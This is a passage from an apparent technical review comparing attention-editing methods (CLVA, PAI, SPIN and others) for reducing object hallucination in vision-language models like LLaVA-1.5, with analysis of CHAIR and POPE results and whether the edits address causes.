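The penalty alone did not change caption length, but its effect on CHAIR<sub>I</sub> was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). The adapter accounts for most of the improvement, and it halved the length of the captions, unsurprisingly, since the human captions it was trained to favor are short. With both changes, recall (the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions) fell from 78% to 70%. Together with the change in CHAIR<sub>I</sub>, this implies that the captions mentioned roughly half as many hallucinated objects and a tenth fewer real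 ones.

The researchers also compared the methods with the same limits on output length:

| Token limit | Original: CHAIR<sub>S</sub> | Original: words | Both changes: CHAIR<sub>S</sub> | Both changes: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0% | 49.5 | 21.5% | 27.9 |
| 80 | 36.5% | 60.8 | 23.0% | 29.6 |
| 128 | 51.3% | 84.2 | 21.5% | 43.7 |

They point out that the relative reduction grows from 23% at 64 tokens to 58% at 128, which rules out truncation as the only explanation. But the edited captions are much shorter at every token limit. A fairer comparison is between the edited captions at 128 tokens, with 43.7 words, and the original captions at 64 tokens, with 49.5 words. There, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> differs by 6.5 percentage points instead of 29.8, so most of the gain at 128 tokens may come from the captions being shorter.

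A control experiment gives stronger evidence that the choice of heads matters. The researchers trained a second adapter in the same way on 32 other heads, chosen at random, with the same number in each layer. On a separate set of 200 images, it scored 40.0% on CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, no better than the original model, while the adapter for the selected heads scored 10.0%. Training on short captions is therefore not enough by itself to lower the score. But the selected heads could be the ones that control how long a caption is or how readily the model names objects. It is also unclear why the adapter for the selected heads scored 10.0% here and 26.5% in the main test, since the difference is too large to be explained by the sample of images.

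The fixed-length tests include SPIN, an earlier method that suppresses whichever heads attend least to the image at each step. SPIN raised CHAIR<sub>S</sub> from 28.0% to 30.3% at 64 tokens. At 128 tokens, it lowered CHAIR<sub>S</sub> from 51.3% to 47.5% but barely changed CHAIR<sub>I</sub>. Low image attention at a given step seems to be a poor guide to which heads to suppress.

### Strengthening the image in the middle layers

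Jiang and colleagues edited every head in a range of layers. Having linked hallucination to weak image attention and scattered heads, they tried to correct both by raising the score that each head gives each image token before the softmax:

$$\tilde S_i^{(\ell,h)}=S_i^{(\ell,h)}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H}\left|S_i^{(\ell,h')}\right|$$

*S<sub>i</sub>* is the score for image token *i*, *H* is the number of heads and *α* is the strength of the edit. If three heads give a patch scores of 2, −1 and 3, the average absolute score is 2. With *α* at 0.5, every head's score for that patch rises by 1, which multiplies the patch's weight relative to text by about 2.7. If a patch's scores are a tenth as large, they rise by only 0.1.

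The edit therefore shifts attention towards patches with large scores in many heads, but it also raises attention to the image as a whole. Xu and colleagues use a related edit that replaces the average with the median and adds most where heads disagree. Both groups tested different layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO images:

| Edited layers | Jiang: CHAIR<sub>S</sub> | Jiang: F1 | Xu: CHAIR<sub>S</sub> | Xu: F1 |
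|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 76.7% | 53.0% | 76.7% |
| 0–4 | 31.0% | 77.1% | 24.6% | 75.2% |
| 5–18 | 25.0% | 76.1% | 20.4% | 76.4% |
| 19–26 | 53.4% | 77.5% | – | – |
| 27–31 | 53.4% | 77.2% | – | – |
| 19–31 | – | – | 51.6% | 76.1% |

Both groups take the result for layers 5 to 18 as support for their view that hallucination arises there. But editing layers 0 to 4, about a third as many, gives most of the same benefit, and neither group places the fault in those early layers. A simpler explanation is that an edit can affect only the layers after it. Strengthening attention to the image early gives the model many layers to use the extra information, whereas by layer 19 the word may already be determined.

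It is also doubtful that the edits work by making the heads agree. Jiang and colleagues compared their edit, which shares scores between heads, with one from an earlier method, PAI, which strengthens each head using only that head's own scores. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, PAI's edit reduced CHAIR<sub>S</sub> to 26.6%, almost as low as the 25.0% with the shared edit. Sharing scores mattered more in Shikra-7B, where PAI's edit gave 45.8% and the shared edit 23.8%, and in MiniGPT-4-7B, where they gave 30.2% and 21.4%.

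The edit by Xu and colleagues raises a head's score when it is above or below the median, so it also doesn't straightforwardly pull heads towards a consensus. If the median is 1 and an outlying head gives a background patch a score of 9, the edit raises that score further. Xu and colleagues rely on larger increases elsewhere in the image to outweigh it after the softmax.

They also tried subtracting from the scores of background regions, which should have reduced errors if attention to the background caused them. Instead, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> rose from 20.4% with the additive edit alone to between 31.6% and 41.4%, increasing with the strength of the subtraction. They suggest that the background gives the model useful context. The additive edit evidently doesn't work by moving attention away from regions that seem irrelevant.

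These results seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that raising image attention does not help. One possible reason is that Jiang and colleagues edited all 32 heads in each of 14 layers, while Yang and colleagues edited 20 heads in total. The kind of edit may matter too. Suppose a head gives text 0.76 of its attention, the image 0.16 and the system prompt 0.08. Tripling the image weights after the softmax leaves the text at 0.76 unless the weights are rescaled. Adding 1 to the image scores before the softmax raises the image's share to 0.34 and cuts the text's share to 0.60. The successful edits may therefore work partly by reducing attention to text.

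### Pulling late layers back to the middle

*Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* describes the edit aimed most directly at drift. Its method, CLVA, tries to stop attention in late layers from returning to the pattern of the first layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it works in three steps:

1. Take an attention map from the visually sensitive heads of layer 14 and another from the visually insensitive heads of layer 1.
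2. In each map, mark the patches whose attention is more than two standard deviations above the average.
3. In the late layers, multiply attention to the patches marked in layer 14 by 15 and attention to those marked in layer 1 by 0.1, then rescale the weights.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> fell from 53.0% to 48.0% and CHAIR<sub>I</sub> from 15.2% to 12.7%, while recall rose from 76.7% to 80.2%. For InstructBLIP, CHAIR<sub>S</sub> fell from 57.0% to 50.2% and recall rose from 70.4% to 74.0%. A causal account predicts this pattern, in which false objects are removed and real ones are kept. The effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B is modest, however. Of 500 captions, 25 fewer contained a hallucination, and some of that difference could be chance.

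The edit also increases the image's total share of attention. Suppose a late head gives the image 10% of its attention, including 4% to patches marked in layer 14 and none to those marked in layer 1. Multiplying the 4% by 15 and rescaling over all tokens raises the image's share to 42%. The benefit may come from this increase rather than from attention returning to the right places. Multiplying attention to the same number of random patches would help separate these two explanations.

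Yang and colleagues did run the edit in reverse, strengthening the patches marked in layer 1 and weakening those marked in layer 14. This is the only test among these studies that tries to make drift worse. They ran it on yes/no questions, not captions:

| Edit | POPE accuracy | POPE F1 | MME hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 84.6% | 515 |
| Strengthen layer-14 patches | 87.0% | 85.4% | 655 |
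| Weaken layer-1 patches | 87.1% | 85.5% | 644 |
| Both | 88.3% | 87.0% | 667 |
| Both, reversed | 86.2% | 83.7% | 505 |

This part of MME, another set of yes/no questions, covers the existence, number, position and colour of objects. The researchers describe the loss from the reversed edit as significant, but it is far smaller than the gain from the normal edit. On POPE's 3,000 random COCO questions, the reversed edit causes about 17 more wrong answers. Late attention may already have drifted so far that pushing it further made little difference.

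The extra errors also seem to be denials of real objects rather than hallucinations. Half of the questions concern objects that are present. With 86.2% accuracy on such a set, F1 is lowest, at about 84.0%, when every error is a wrong "no". The reported F1 is slightly below that, perhaps because some answers were neither "yes" nor "no". Nearly all the errors after the reversed edit must therefore have been wrong "no" answers, so making drift worse did not noticeably lead the model to accept absent objects.

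The same reasoning applies to CLVA's main POPE results. CLVA raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 84.8% to 86.0% over all nine sets of questions. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the model recognised about 84% of the real objects instead of 82%, but that hallucination did not fall, because the model still wrongly accepted about 12% of the absent objects.

### Why one late edit helps and another does not

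CLVA lowered CHAIR<sub>S</sub> by 5 points, whereas the edit by Jiang and colleagues raised it by 0.4 points, whether it was applied to layers 19 to 26 or 27 to 31. The results differ less than these figures suggest, because 0.4 points is only two captions in 500 and the edit in layers 19 to 26 lowered CHAIR<sub>I</sub> from 15.6% to 14.3%. Xu and colleagues' edit in layers 19 to 31 lowered CHAIR<sub>I</sub> to 13.8%, and CLVA's reduction was a little larger, at 2.5 points. Late edits may have small effects that a count of affected captions sometimes misses.

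The two methods also take their corrections from different layers, which could explain the rest. Jiang and colleagues strengthen the patches that already have large scores in the layer they are editing. If attention in that layer has drifted to the wrong place, the edit reinforces the mistake. CLVA takes its target from layer 14, before the supposed drift. This explanation favours the late-return account, and running CLVA with a target from the late layers could test it.

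But the two edits also differ in strength. Multiplying a weight by 15 adds 2.7 to its score before the softmax. At a strength of 0.5, Jiang and colleagues' edit would add that much only if the average absolute score were 5.4. CLVA may also start earlier, since the paper describes the edited layers only as the region where attention drifts. If that region begins soon after layer 14, it includes some of the layers where the other edits work well.

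### Fewer false objects, and fewer real ones

A model that names no objects has a CHAIR<sub>S</sub> of zero, so it matters what else an edit removes. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of their edit, and Xu and colleagues compared theirs with the version that subtracts from the background. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in order of CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, show how quickly the balance can change:

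| Edit | CHAIR<sub>S</sub> | CHAIR<sub>I</sub> | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 15.6% | 76.7% |
| Jiang, strength 0.4 | 41.6% | 11.5% | 78.1% |
| Xu, strongest subtraction | 41.4% | 10.9% | 78.4% |
| Jiang, strength 0.5 | 25.0% | 6.7% | 76.1% |
| Xu, no subtraction | 20.4% | 4.9% | 76.4% |
| Jiang, strength 0.6 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 49.3% |

At a strength of 0.6, hallucination almost disappears, but F1 falls to 49.3%. With so few false mentions, that F1 means the captions name only about a third of the objects in the image. The preferred strength of 0.5 is close to this sharp drop. F1 there is almost the same as without the edit, but precision is higher, so recall must have fallen, probably from about 70% to 64%.

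These recall estimates assume that precision is the share of mentioned objects that are real. *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* reports a higher recall for the unedited model, 76.7%. Jiang and colleagues report the same number as F1, and the two papers give the same CHAIR<sub>S</sub>, so one of them may have mislabelled the measure.

The result at 0.4 is better evidence of selective correction. False objects became less common and F1 rose, with little or no loss of real objects. Results on AMBER, a benchmark with fuller object annotations, also support this. When Wang and colleagues tested the edit on it in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, the share of false objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions fell from 6.9% to 3.5%, while the share of the image's objects that the captions covered fell only from 51.0% to 50.2%. The edits can therefore do more than shorten captions.

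Object counts do not measure writing quality. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, at the preferred strength, the caption describes a living room as decorated with a variety of furniture and artwork, then repeats this almost word for word four sentences later. In another, the edited caption leaves out the couch, chair, two bottles and cell phone that the original caption mentions around a woman at a laptop.

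The strength at which F1 drops sharply depends on the model. At a strength of 0.7, MiniGPT-4-7B's F1 falls only from 71.1% to 67.4%. LLaVA-1.5-13B's F1 falls to 40.0%, and 26.3% of the few objects it still mentions are hallucinated, compared with 14.6% before the edit. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the LLaVA models are more sensitive because they have many more image tokens, so the same increase per token produces a much larger total increase.

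### Remedies that leave the attention alone

Several methods reduce hallucination without correcting the attention pattern. *Same Attention, Different Truths* combines two of them. For each noun that fails the logit-lens check, the method masks the most attended patches and has the model write a new caption. If the object still appears in the new caption, the method blends the model's word scores for the masked image with the logit-lens reading of the most attended patch. In the kitchen example, this would raise the score of "vent" at the point where the model was about to write "microwave".

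LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR<sub>S</sub> fell from 49.8% to 26.8% and its CHAIR<sub>I</sub> from 20.4% to 10.0%. On AMBER, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 32.0% to 14.7%, while object coverage stayed at about 51%. The second remedy leaves attention in the same place and makes more use of the information there. Its success fits the view that the model sometimes attends to informative patches but does not use their contents.

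*SAKED* uses attention only to choose between layers. At each step, it scores every candidate layer on how much its attention heads overlap, how little the word probabilities change from the previous layer, and how little attention has shifted since the previous word, then adds up the three scores. Among the model's 20 most probable words, it favours those that the most stable layer supports more strongly than the least stable layer does.

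The complete method lowered CHAIR<sub>S</sub> from 49.2% to 39.6% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 40.0% to 32.2% in Qwen2.5-VL. The comparison doesn't include recall or F1, so we can't tell how many real objects the captions lost. In the LLaVA-1.5 ablation, where the complete method's CHAIR<sub>S</sub> was 38.0% rather than 39.6%, leaving out the head-overlap score raised it to 44.8%, a larger increase than leaving out either of the other two scores. This shows that head overlap helps to pick a useful layer, but not that low overlap produced the false words, because the method never changes the overlap.

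HaloProbe also does not change the model's internals, and it improved LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE more than CLVA did, although the two tests used different questions. A signal can evidently help correct errors whether or not it causes them.

### From a successful edit to a cause

Extra attention to the image may correct errors that weak attention did not cause. Suppose a model is about to write "bench" because the caption so far makes a bench likely, and its attention to the image is the same as for any real object. Doubling that attention could still supply enough evidence to reject the word. This is a serious possibility because edits in layers 0 to 4 succeed and CLVA improves the recognition of real objects on POPE.

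A failed edit is equally hard to interpret. The edit might change attention too late to alter the word, or it might strengthen the wrong patches. In either case, the failure would not rule out an earlier fault in attention.

To connect an edit's benefit with drift, researchers would have to show that the edit reduced drift at the words it corrected and helped most where drift had been greatest. CLVA's heat maps show attention in the late layers moving back to relevant regions in a few examples, but an edit that multiplies attention to those regions by 15 is bound to produce such maps. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report whether their edits reduced layer-to-layer drift or head disagreement at hallucinated words.

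The unusual attention pattern may be part of the model's response to an error, and Wang and colleagues leave this possibility open for Role-Break. In their image-heavy cluster, heads give the image more attention than usual around a false word. If this extra attention helps the model detect evidence against the word, returning the heads to their normal roles would make the hallucination more likely, while raising image attention everywhere would strengthen the correction.
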